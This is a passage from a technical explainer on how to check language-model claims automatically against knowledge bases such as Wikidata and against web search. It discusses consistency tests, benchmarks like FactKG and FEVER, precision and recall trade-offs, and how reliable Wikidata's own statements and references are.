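Researchers call this kind of failed recall the reversal curse. In the best-known example, which the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) repeats, GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reproduces the effect with a small Llama model and 100 randomly matched couples. After training on each marriage in only one direction, the model never answered the reverse question correctly. Adding constructed examples to the training data raised its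 accuracy to nearly 50%. The cause could be the order of the names in the training text or a failure to learn what the relation means. According to *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), most earlier evaluations favour the first explanation but do not fully rule out the second.

For a checker, the 78 made-up answers are a bigger problem than the 13 empty ones. If a program tests the true claim that Clara married Otto by asking the model who Otto's wife was, the model may well give a made-up name. The program then finds a contradiction, but the error is in the new answer rather than in the claim being tested.

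Programs can also create contradictions by reversing a relation during extraction. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) tested five small open models on 5,457 sentences. The models had to pick the relation between two names from three options: the right one, its inverse and an unrelated one. On sentences from one source, the average score was 35% when the question ran in one direction and 54% in the other. Sentences from another source showed no clear difference.

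Part of the difficulty may lie in the test itself. One of its sentences mentions the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and the expected relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr" is "child". That fits everyday English, since Aage is the child, but in Wikidata the triple (Aage, child, Niels Bohr) would mean that Niels is Aage's child. If an extractor uses the everyday convention and the schema uses Wikidata's, a correct biography will appear to contain parents born after their children.

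### Asking the model again with "not", "and" or "or"

A program can also ask the model to judge related claims and check whether the answers are compatible. *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024; not the Ghosh of the GPTKB audit) defines compatibility for three kinds of claims. A model that accepts a claim should reject its negation, and vice versa. It should accept "A and B" only if it accepts both parts, and "A or B" only if it accepts at least one. The paper tests models on claims built from knowledge graphs. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the models had poor consistency on complex claims and that further training with facts from the graph improved it.

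These negations replace the value in a claim with a false one instead of adding the word "not". For example, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" becomes "Paris is the capital of Spain". This requires knowing that the new value is false. Marie Curie was both a Polish and a French citizen, so if the test replaced "Polish" with "French", a model that rightly accepted both claims would look inconsistent. Without outside facts, the test is safe only for functional properties, which have at most one value for each subject.

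Inserting "not" avoids that problem, but models from 2026 still handle negation badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly. On average, the models gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of these cases. On the two sets of factual questions, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 45% and 56% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 34% and 49% of the time.

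These repeats are contradictions, but flagging them would produce only false alarms because the original answers were all correct. Among the six open models, repeats were also more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. Yoon and colleagues looked inside four of those models and found that "not" mostly works by weakening the original answer and strengthening a default alternative, such as Paris for capitals. When the model associates Madrid strongly enough with Spain, it still answers "Madrid". A checker that relied on negated questions would therefore often flag the correct answers in which a model is most confident.

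### Comparing repeated answers

Instead of changing the question, a program can ask the same one many times. The idea is that a model which knows a fact will keep repeating it, while invented details will vary from one answer to the next. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, apply this to single triples and use no outside source at all. A language model extracts triples from the original answer and from the further answers, using the same list of names and relations so that the triples are easy to match. In the simplest version, the score for a triple is

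1 − (further answers that contain the triple ÷ all further answers).

If the chatbot writes ten more biographies of Clara and four of them name Otto as her husband, the marriage gets a score of 0.6. A higher score means the claim is more likely to be invented. In another version, a language model reads each additional answer and decides whether it supports the triple, which also catches answers that make the same claim in different words.

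The main test used Llama 3.1 70B to check biographies written by GPT-3. GPT-4o labelled 5,488 triples by comparing them with Wikipedia. Each method's score measures how well it ranked false triples above true ones, with 100 being perfect. The version that reads the answers scored 93.4, and simple counting scored 88.0. An earlier method that rates whole sentences scored 86.2, but it was at a disadvantage because it was not designed to rate triples. Random scoring reached 65.8, which is high because about two-thirds of the triples were unsupported. The earlier method was slightly better at judging whole sentences in these biographies, scoring 93.6 against 92.5.

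The researchers also gave GPT-4o the list of suspect triples and asked it to correct the biographies. The share of factual sentences rose to 31%, compared with 23% when GPT-4o had no list and 25% when it had a list of suspect sentences. Most sentences were still wrong, because GPT-4o had to make the corrections from memory. The experiment used the cut-off score that worked best on the same biographies, so the gain may be smaller on new text. Sawczyn and colleagues make much the same criticism of an earlier method, GCA, whose developers tuned six settings on the test data.

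It is not clear how well this works for newer models. GPT-3 made so many mistakes that its made-up claims varied a lot. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be misconceptions that it repeats every time. Counting would then give a false claim the best possible score, 0.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model gives reasons assuming that a claim is true, then assuming that it is false. Given the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that is confident of the right answer should name Canberra both times, while an unsure one hedges. This method also measures the model's confidence, which can be high even when its answer is false.

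### What contradiction and agreement are worth

Two contradictory claims cannot both be true, and a program can establish that without any outside source. It can't tell which one is false. Suppose a group of k claims cannot all be true, and each would otherwise have had the same independent probability p of being true. The probability that a particular one is false is then roughly

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − pᵏ).

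If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, each claim in a contradictory pair has a 53% chance of being false. In a contradictory group of three, such as the claims about Clara's mother and the two birth dates, the chance is 37% for each claim. Without the contradiction, it would be 10%. The contradiction is a good reason for a person to look at the claims, but it isn't enough to mark any of them "refuted".

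Agreement between claims proves much less than a contradiction does. If the chatbot had given Helene's birth year as 1875 and Clara's employer as a bridge-building firm, the biography would pass every test, even though Clara never existed. A checking model can also be consistent but wrong. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues report a case with a perfect consistency of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.25. A model that accepted every claim would get the same figures on claims of the form "A and B" if all four combinations of true and false parts were equally common.

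A sentence can be false even when every triple extracted from it is true. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GCA, gives the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity". Einstein proposed the theory and won the prize, but he didn't win it for the theory. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) make a similar point about what readers infer in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" suggests that the fight came first. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading, although both halves are true. They propose having a language model list the likely inferences so that a program can check those as well, which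 again makes the result depend on a model's judgement.

Consistency tests are most useful for claims that the knowledge base can't settle, such as those about real subjects with no Wikidata entry. For these claims, a contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a program can find without searching elsewhere. When the checker finds one, it should leave the verdict at "not settled" and show the conflicting sentences side by side.

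The schema can also settle some otherwise unsettled claims by letting the program check another person's entry. Clara has no entry, but Otto may have one. If Otto's entry has "no value" for spouse, the symmetric rule refutes the claim that Clara married him. Likewise, if Helene's entry lists Clara as her child and the knowledge base records that Helene was a woman, together they support the claim that Helene was Clara's mother.

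## How accurate these checkers are

Even a well-built checker will refute some true claims, support some false ones and leave many of both unsettled. A single accuracy figure hides which of these happens most, so published tests usually report precision and recall as well. Precision is the share of a checker's verdicts that are right. If it refutes 20 claims and 15 of them are false, its refutations have a precision of 75%. Recall is the share of the relevant claims that it finds. If the text contained 60 false claims, refuting 15 of them gives a recall of 25%. (This is not the same as the recall of a knowledge base.) The F1 score combines the two:

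F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

In this example it is 37.5%.

### FactKG, a test built from DBpedia

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) built *FactKG*, a set of 108,675 claims for testing checkers against DBpedia, the knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. The supported claims came from sentences that linguists had written to express DBpedia triples, such as "AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft", about a cruise ship and its shipyard. To make refuted claims, a program replaced a name with another of the same type or swapped the relation for a similar one. Some claims combine several facts, contain a "not", or assert only that something exists ("Meyer Werft had a parent company"). Others connect facts without naming the entity they share, as in "AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg". Every claim is labelled either supported or refuted.

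In 2023, the best system got 77.65% of the claims right. BERT, a small language model, got 65.20% when given the claims without any evidence. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 51.35%.

*Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) tested several methods on FactKG. BERT reached 92.68% accuracy when trained on FactKG's claims together with the DBpedia statements about the names in each claim. On a sample of 300 claims, GPT-4.1-mini got 74.67% right from memory and 84.00% when it could read the statements. Most of that gain came from claims that something exists. The statements made no difference on claims with a missing link, perhaps because they covered only one step from each name. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

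BERT, which dates from 2018, did better than GPT-4.1-mini, but it had trained on more than 86,000 of FactKG's own claims and so could learn how the false ones were typically made. One of the study's simpler methods shows an example of such a pattern. It used 29 statistics about the DBpedia statements around each claim, and the most informative was the number of disconnected pieces those statements formed. This is probably a side effect of how Kim and colleagues made false claims. Their program chose replacement names more than four steps away in DBpedia from every name in the original claim, so a false claim often mentions two unrelated things.

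A checker that had learned to look for unrelated names would probably miss many of a language model's errors, since the model's wrong values are usually closely related to the right ones. The pattern can't explain all of BERT's success, though, because the method based on the 29 statistics got only 66.54% right.

### Claims that always have an entry

A more basic limitation of FactKG is that it measures how often a checker is right when the knowledge base has the relevant facts, but not how often the knowledge base has them. Its claims come from DBpedia, so they always fit a triple or a simple combination of triples, and DBpedia always contains their subjects. Zhou and colleagues, who built the medical checker FAITH, make the same point about earlier fact-checking tests, in which researchers often generated the claims from the same graph that the checker used, so every name matched an entry.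 In free text from a model, most claims may fail one of the coverage tests.

FactKG also lists the DBpedia entries each claim is about, so checkers can skip the linking step, where many systems fail. A 2025 checker that had to find the entries itself and was not trained on FactKG reached an F1 score of only 77.4% on it. That system differed in other ways too, so linking may explain only part of the gap.

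The mix of true and false claims is also unrealistic. In the sample of 300, 177 claims were false and 123 were true. With DBpedia's statements in front of it, GPT-4.1-mini correctly refuted 166 of the false claims (94%) but also refuted 37 of the true ones (30%). Its refutations therefore had a precision of 166 ÷ 203, or 82%, which sounds usable. But precision depends on how many claims are false to begin with. If a share p of the claims is false, and the checker refutes 94% of false claims and 30% of true ones, then

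precision of refutations = 0.94p ÷ (0.94p + 0.30(1 − p)).

If 20% of the claims are false, 44% of the checker's refutations would be correct. If only 5% are false, 14% would be correct. The same checker would therefore become much less useful as the model it checks gets more accurate.

Newer benchmarks fix part of the problem by including claims that the data can't settle. *ClaimDB* (2026) pairs 53,368 claims with 80 databases, and for 23,984 of the claims (45%) the right answer is "not enough info". Some of these concern facts the database doesn't record, some are opinions, and others are about what would have happened under different circumstances. A checker that always picks "supported" or "refuted" can't score above 55%. This makes the benchmark a much better test of whether a checker can identify unanswerable claims, although the researchers still chose how many to include.

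### Looking in the graph first and on the web second

A checker can also use the knowledge base first and search the web only if needed. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links the names in a claim to DBpedia, retrieves statements about them and keeps the five most relevant. A model then classifies the claim. If the result is "not enough information", the system rewrites the claim as several Google searches and keeps the five most relevant snippets, and a model classifies the claim again.

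The main test used 1,000 claims from FEVER, a benchmark based on Wikipedia, and excluded claims labeled "not enough information". The judges were GPT-4o mini and DeBERTa, a smaller entailment model.

| Evidence | Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o mini | 82.6% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| Graph only | GPT-4o mini | 94.4% | 73.4% | 82.6% |
| Web only | GPT-4o mini | 91.2% | 90.8% | 90.9% |
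| Graph, then web | GPT-4o mini for both | 92.0% | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| Graph, then web | GPT-4o mini, then DeBERTa | 93.0% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Graph, then web | DeBERTa, then GPT-4o mini | 88.3% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

The graph was more precise than the web search, but many claims could not be settled with it. When GPT-4o mini judged both stages, checking the graph before searching the web raised the F1 score by less than one point, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 claims. When DeBERTa judged the web snippets, the F1 score rose more, from 89.5% for the web alone to 92.7%, but that gain partly came from having GPT-4o mini judge the graph stage.

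In the last row, where DeBERTa judges claims in the graph stage, the combination did five points worse than GPT-4o mini with web search alone. The system stops at the first verdict, so the web stage can't correct a claim that the graph stage gets wrong. Putting a knowledge base first makes sense only if that stage passes every uncertain claim on to the web stage.

Kolli and colleagues report that one version of the system needed the web for only about 23% of the claims and reached a verdict on the rest using DBpedia. DBpedia would probably be enough for a much smaller share of the claims in a chatbot's answers, because FEVER's claims and DBpedia's facts both come from Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini may also have judged some claims from memory, since it scored 80.1% without any evidence.

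Accuracy was 93.1% without the "not enough information" claims and 70.2% in a separate test that kept them. The lower figure is closer to what a user would experience. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no proper way of handling claims that lack enough evidence to settle.

They also suspected that some of the "not enough information" labels were wrong. They took 150 claims with that label for which their system had consistently found evidence, and asked two people and a language model whether the evidence was sufficient. In over 70% of cases, at least one of the people said it was. The sample contained only claims for which the system had found evidence, so this figure can't be applied to all such labels. Requiring only one person to agree is also a lenient standard, and the two people often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect,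 was 0.385. Still, where these labels are wrong, the benchmark penalises a checker for finding good evidence and so underestimates its accuracy.

### Wrong answers in the benchmarks

*AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes a checker that draws its evidence from the web, found similar problems in AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. The checker's mistakes often coincided with noisy data or with claims whose correct verdict was ambiguous. When two good checkers are a few points apart on such a test, the difference may come from the labels.

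FactKG's labels are cleaner for claims made by substitution. Two graduate students reviewed 1,000 of these claims and agreed that 99.4% were false. A claim can still be true after a substitution, for example if a program changes "The White House is in Washington, D.C." to "The White House is in America".

Some of FactKG's claims count as false only because DBpedia lacks a statement. For example, when GPT-4.1-mini checked "Keith Haring had a predecessor" from memory, it sensibly took "predecessor" to mean an artist who had influenced Haring. The benchmark's label is "refuted", because DBpedia records no predecessor for him. Upadhyay and colleagues count this as a case where the graph helped. The graph did help the model match the label, but only by applying the closed-world assumption, which treats missing statements as false. FactKG therefore rewards checkers for an assumption that would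 cause errors in practice. Its facts also date from October 2015, so a checker that uses current data could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### The medical checker and the clinicians

A better test of usefulness is whether a checker agrees with experts about text that a model wrote freely. Zhou and colleagues ran this test on FAITH, which scores medical claims by the paths between concepts in the UMLS vocabulary. Twenty UK clinicians each rated five answers to medical questions, and at least two clinicians rated each answer. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or an official source.

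FAITH's scores correlated at 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This was higher than for any other automatic method in the study, including one that uses a language model to check claims against text. It is a good result for a method that needs no reference answers. However, the answers covered only 16 questions, and part of the correlation may reflect only that the official answers were better than GPT-4o's, which were better than Llama's.

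A doctor also needs to know which claim is wrong. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they had given less than the top score for factuality. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%. In 83.6% of the answers, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. That is a lenient test, because five claims picked at random from an answer with ten would include the marked one half the time.

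These figures suggest that FAITH could help someone decide which answers to read first. They don't justify using it to approve answers without human review, particularly since it leaves out claims it can't match to UMLS. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also old models, and the errors of newer ones may be harder to find.

### Searching the web and asking a model to judge

The main alternative to a knowledge base is to search the web and have a language model judge the results. This approach grew out of FActScore, a 2023 method that splits biographies written by a model into short facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. Its successor, SAFE, extended the idea to other subjects and used Google for evidence. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, then limited the check to verifiable claims.

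In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore by having two of them independently label 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. VeriScore's verdicts matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people agreed with each other on only 78%, so by that measure VeriScore is about as good as a human judge.

The 84% combines two verdicts that differ greatly in accuracy. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, largely because it gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which the search found no support. So web search with a judge is good at confirming claims but much worse at finding errors. A team that treated every rejection as an error would be wrong about a third of the time.

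*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses a similar method in BeQu, a benchmark that prompts models for everything they can state about each of 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia. The judge, an open model named Gemma 4 26B, uses the ten most relevant passages from a stored collection to label each triple as supported, contradicted or neither. Its labels matched human labels for 83% of about 200 sampled triples, with a margin of error of around five points.

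That is good enough for ranking models, BeQu's main purpose, but the overall agreement rate doesn't show how well the judge finds errors. Across 20 models, the judge marked only 7.0% of triples as contradicted. If it disagrees with people 17% of the time, those disagreements could include most of the contradictions or hardly any.

The judge left another 43.8% of the triples undecided, sometimes because the right passage wasn't among the ten. For example, a model gave the location of one college in India as Rajarhat, but the passages gave only Kolkata, which includes Rajarhat. The judge was right to leave this triple undecided, but a web-based check can have large gaps too.

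These tests all concern fairly stable facts. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (2026), Arya, Yenne and Kumar tested their system, RealTiCheck, on news. They hired seven professional fact-checkers for a six-day study of 174 claims, all less than 24 hours old. RealTiCheck searches for relevant articles, has a model judge each one, and calls a claim supported if a large enough share of the articles support it.

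With the threshold at 75% of the evidence, 88% of the checker's "supported" verdicts agreed with the fact-checkers. At 25%, it confirmed more claims and had its best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 score of 83% for supported claims. The score rose to 87% on claims where the fact-checkers all agreed with each other, so some of the checker's apparent errors were on claims that the fact-checkers also disagreed about. An adjustable threshold is useful because a newsroom may want to limit false alarms on an ordinary day but miss as little as possible during an election.

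RealTiCheck's only other verdict is that the evidence does not support the claim, which covers both false claims and claims that nobody has reported on yet. The claims also came from the news, not from a chatbot. Even so, a knowledge base couldn't match its rate of agreement with professionals on recent news, because few of the claims would have an entry.

### What each method does better

Only Kolli and colleagues tested both the graph and web search on the same claims. On FEVER, the graph was slightly more precise (94.4% against 91.2%), but web search found far more of the answers. Comparing scores across other studies is risky because they use different claims and labels. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) reports 94.3% accuracy for a team of AI agents that check statements against databases. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports 76.4% for a small model that checks the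 real-world claims in AVeriTeC by searching the web. The difference probably has more to do with the claims than with the two kinds of evidence, because a table contains what is needed to check statements about it, while claims from public debate may have no clear answer.

The web covers more than Wikidata does. Amatya and colleagues took biographical claims that a web search had supported and checked them again using only the person's Wikipedia article, which supported two-fifths of them. Wikidata usually contains less about a person than their Wikipedia article does, so it would probably confirm even fewer.

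Checking claims against a snapshot of a knowledge base is more repeatable than checking them against a live web search, which may return different pages next week. But both methods usually rely on a language model to extract the claims, and the extracted claims can vary between runs, so a checker that uses a snapshot can still give different results. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's scoring twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

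Checks against web evidence can also be repeatable. BeQu stores a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents for each subject, and its judge is an open model that anyone can run. However, someone has to choose the subjects in advance, and the stored documents leave out much of the web. In a test on 100 subjects, 20 documents contained only 41% of the information in 200 documents.

Knowledge bases have less of an advantage in traceability than they used to, because AI agents can now link to their sources too. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, describes an agent that checked 82 photos from social media overnight and linked to its sources. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and linked to an announcement that the Xbox version would not come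 out until June 2005. Readers can open that link to check the evidence. Looking up a single statement would not have exposed the fake. However, Caulfield gives no error rate and says that the results still need human validation.

A Wikidata verdict is quicker to inspect than one based on web pages because the evidence is one statement with, ideally, one source. With web evidence, the reader also has to judge whether the page is reliable and whether the model's reasoning holds. Wikidata's advantage shrinks when a language model judges the statements. In the FactKG test, GPT-4.1-mini received an average of 37 statements per claim and cited about six. Upadhyay and colleagues left it to future work to check whether the cited statements justified its verdicts.

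For most free text, web search with a good judge is the stronger method overall. A knowledge base is better for simple facts about well-known subjects when someone may later have to defend the verdict, and especially for refuting claims, where web search is weakest.

### How to test a checker

A team cannot predict from these scores how a checker will perform on the team's own system. To find out, the team has to draw a random sample of the system's real answers, split them into claims and have people label each claim as true, false or impossible to determine. The labellers should not see the checker's verdicts, which could influence them. They also need sources other than the knowledge base, because otherwise they may count a verdict as correct when it rests on an error in the base. At least two people should label each claim, and a third can settle disagreements, because the two people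 in the VeriScore audit disagreed on more than a fifth of the claims.

The report on the test should then give three figures:

- **Coverage:** the share of all claims that the checker supports or refutes.
- **Precision of refutations:** the share of refuted claims that are really false.
- **Missed errors:** the share of all false claims that the checker does not refute, whether it supports them or leaves them unsettled.

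The following example shows why one accuracy figure can't replace them. All of its numbers are illustrative. A chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and a checker that uses a knowledge base produces these verdicts:

| | Supported | Refuted | Not settled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 222 | 6 | 672 | 900 |
| False claims | 4 | 18 | 78 | 100 |
| Total | 226 | 24 | 750 | 1,000 |

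The checker settles 250 of the 1,000 claims, a coverage of 25%, and gets 240 of those 250 right. Its developers could therefore truthfully advertise an accuracy of 96%, even though it misses 82 of the 100 errors and only 18 of its 24 refutations (75%) are correct.

Nearly all of the missed errors are among the unsettled claims. Even if the checker made no mistakes on the 250 claims it settled, it would catch only 22 of the 100 errors. The 96% is also less impressive than it looks, because 228 of the settled claims are true. A program that marked all 250 as "supported" without looking anything up would be 91% accurate and catch no errors.

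If the team can't label all 1,000 claims, it is better to sample each verdict separately, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about five refutations. For example, the team could label all 24 refuted claims, 100 of the supported ones and 200 of the unsettled ones, then scale up the results for each group. If 21 of the 200 unsettled claims turn out to be false, that suggests about 79 false claims among all 750. The true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 110, so the checker may be catching as few as 14% of the errors or as many as 25%, and missing most of them either way.

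An automatic judge can extend the sample if people also check the judge. Hu and colleagues did something similar for the knowledge base they drew from GPT-5.1. People labelled 200 items, and an agent with web search labelled 1,000 using the same categories. A team doing this should compare the judge's labels with the human labels separately for each verdict, because a judge like VeriScore can be excellent at accepting claims but poor at rejecting them.

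Running the whole check twice on the same answers also helps show how much its results vary. If the two runs extract different claims or reach different verdicts, a small improvement from one version of the checker to another may be due only to that variation.

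## Errors and bias in the reference

A checker treats Wikidata's entries as correct, so its verdicts can be no better than those entries, though the people who test it can consult other sources. The harm depends on how often the entries are wrong and on whether the language model makes the same mistakes.

### How many statements are wrong

Current estimates of Wikidata's overall error rate, based on a random sample and outside evidence, are hard to find. Most researchers count signs of error instead. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata from October 2014 to January 2021 to find statements that editors had permanently deleted, statements with the deprecated rank, and statements that broke the constraints on Wikidata's property pages.

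Editors had deleted 76.5 million statements, or about one for every 15 that Wikidata held at the end of 2020. But many of these deletions were routine cleanup. About 28% involved an item that editors had merged with a duplicate, and 61.5% of the deleted dates came back as the same date in a different format. Another 10 million statements, a little under 1% of the total, were deprecated. Roughly 90% of these used five properties, mostly to describe stars and other astronomical objects. Astronomy editors evidently keep superseded values and mark them as deprecated, while editors in other fields delete them, so a biography with no deprecated statements may still have had many mistakes in the past.

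Constraints can be mandatory, normal or suggested, from most to least strict. The table shows the share of statements that broke each kind in early 2021.

| Rule | Mandatory | Normal | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject must be of the right type | 0.08% | 0.76% | 20.29% |
| The item must have a certain other statement | 0.02% | 0.82% | 8.01% |
| The inverse statement must exist | 1.99% | 2.79% | 4.55% |
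| The symmetric statement must exist | 0.56% | 1.25% | 6.55% |

Wikidata is far more consistent than a model's own knowledge. In GPTKB, only 16% of GPT-4.1's "spouse" statements appeared in both directions, compared with almost 99% of Wikidata statements under a normal symmetric rule.

These percentages measure how often statements break rules, not how often they are false. A false birth year breaks no rule if the year is plausible. Some correct statements do break a rule, because the rule is too narrow. All 64 uses of the property "towards" broke its type rule, which expected a transport stop, but 28 of them described veins and gave the direction in which the blood flows.

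A broken mandatory rule is a useful sign that a statement may be wrong. Among statements subject to a mandatory type rule, a third of those that were deleted had broken it, compared with 0.08% of those that were kept. Part of that difference may arise because editors use lists of violations to find statements to delete.

Missing qualifiers may be the most troublesome rule violations for a checker. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) cites an estimate that over a million Wikidata statements lack a required qualifier. If the missing qualifier is an end date, the checker may support a claim that stopped being true years ago.

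Researchers have checked samples of facts from two knowledge bases related to Wikidata. Crowd workers judged 99% of 1,386 facts from YAGO to be correct, while annotators accepted only 85% of 9,344 facts from the October 2015 edition of DBpedia. The comparison slightly disadvantages DBpedia, because its sample covered 1,092 properties and YAGO's only 16. Neither figure is an estimate of Wikidata's accuracy, but together they show that error rates can vary widely between large public knowledge bases.

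### How good the sources are

An error in the knowledge base does less damage if someone can open the source and spot it. More than 73% of Wikidata's statements have at least one reference, according to *RQSS*, which describes a system for scoring references. Some of the others don't need one, because Wikidata exempts common knowledge, statements whose subject is its own source (the Harry Potter books name their author), and catalogue numbers that anyone can look up.

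The system gives the references in its samples an average score of 0.58 out of 1. The score combines 34 automatic measures, including whether links use a secure connection, so it doesn't mean that 58% of the references are good. None of the measures requires anyone to read the source.

For *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages*, Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues (2021) sampled Wikidata references in Dutch, English, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish. A program checked the references that led to databases it could query, and five crowd workers examined each of the rest. About 92% of the references were relevant, meaning that the source supported the statement. Only 67% were authoritative, which the researchers judged by the type of author and publisher. References to Wikipedia did not count as authoritative.

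Multiplying 73% by 92% suggests that about two-thirds of Wikidata's statements have a reference that supports them. The estimate is rough because the sample gave the six languages equal weight and the two figures come from different years. An auditor can expect about one statement in three to have either no source to check or one that doesn't support it.

An earlier study of English sources, which *RQSS* summarises, found that about 70% were relevant and 80% authoritative in 2017. The references may have become more relevant since then, but the later study also covered more kinds of reference, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

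### ProVe

People can't read the sources for a billion statements. The paper *ProVe* describes a tool of the same name that checks automatically whether a cited web page supports its Wikidata statement. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the text of the page and splits it into passages.
2. A language model turns the triple into a sentence.
3. A second model scores each passage for relevance to that sentence, and ProVe keeps the best five.
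4. An entailment model estimates whether each of the five supports the sentence, refutes it or does neither, and a final step combines the estimates into a verdict on the page.

The researchers tested ProVe on 416 pairs of statements and references, covering 76 properties. It correctly classified 79.4% of the references as supporting or not supporting their statement. On pages that state the fact in ordinary sentences, it got 87.5% right.

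ProVe did much less well when supporting and non-supporting references were given equal weight, with an F1 score of only 57.4%. If this score and the overall figure come from the same counts, ProVe's F1 score was about 88% for recognising references that support their statement and about 27% for recognising those that don't, which is far too low for an editor looking for bad references. ProVe also had trouble telling passages that refute a statement from passages that don't mention it.

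Only 62.6% of the test's generated sentences were good enough without human help. For another 29.8%, the researchers chose a different name for the property, such as "has child" instead of "child", because "child" alone leaves it unclear who is whose child. They corrected the remaining 7.6% by hand.

ProVe ignores qualifiers. If an editor wrongly gave 2018 as the end of Angela Merkel's time as chancellor, ProVe could accept any page that says she held the office. It also tests only whether the source agrees with the statement, so if the source is wrong, ProVe will confirm the error.

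### FactCheck

Another approach is to have language models judge the base's facts directly. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) introduces FactCheck, a benchmark for testing this. It contains 13,530 facts, none from Wikidata. They are the YAGO and DBpedia samples described above and 2,800 facts from FactBench, a test set whose false facts were made by altering true ones.

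The models were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. They classified each fact first without retrieved text, using several kinds of prompt, and then with passages from a Google search. The researchers excluded pages from the knowledge base's own sources, such as Wikipedia for DBpedia, so that no fact was checked against the source it came from. This table gives the range of F1 scores across the five models with web evidence.

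| Facts | Share that are true | F1 for true facts | F1 for false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 0.83–0.91 | 0.80–0.90 |
| DBpedia | 85% | 0.74–0.82 | 0.33–0.39 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.89–0.96 | 0.02–0.03 |

Shami and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet stable or reliable enough to validate real knowledge bases. For example, only about 14 of the 1,386 YAGO facts are false, but even Mistral, which made the fewest mistakes, misjudged 108, so nearly all the facts it flagged as false must have been true.

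The scarcity of errors in DBpedia explains only part of the drop. A judge that correctly classified 90% of true facts and 90% of false ones would have an F1 score for false facts of 0.90 if half the facts were false, and about 0.73 if 15% were, as in DBpedia. The models scored below 0.40 on DBpedia, so its real mistakes must be much harder to spot than FactBench's artificial ones. DBpedia's wide range of properties probably contributed to the drop too.

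A majority vote among the four open models did not reliably beat the best single model, because the models tended to get the same facts right and wrong.

All five models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARP, a newer agent that does better. It plans an investigation, then consults the graph, Wikipedia and the web. SHARP correctly judged 93.6% of the triples in a test drawn from Wikidata, but half of those triples were false, and the researchers had created the false ones by swapping in another item of the same type. If 2% of real statements are wrong and SHARP is right 93.6% of the time about both true and false statements, only 23% of the statements it flags as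 false would actually be wrong.

### Who has an entry

A knowledge base with no false statements can still be a poor standard for some subjects, because its coverage depends on what volunteers add and what is imported in bulk. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Wikidata had 45.5 million items for scholarly articles and 77.3 million for everything else in July 2026. Articles therefore make up 37% of its items. People make up about 10%, compared with about 19% of the subjects in GPTKB v1.5, a collection of GPT-4.1's knowledge.

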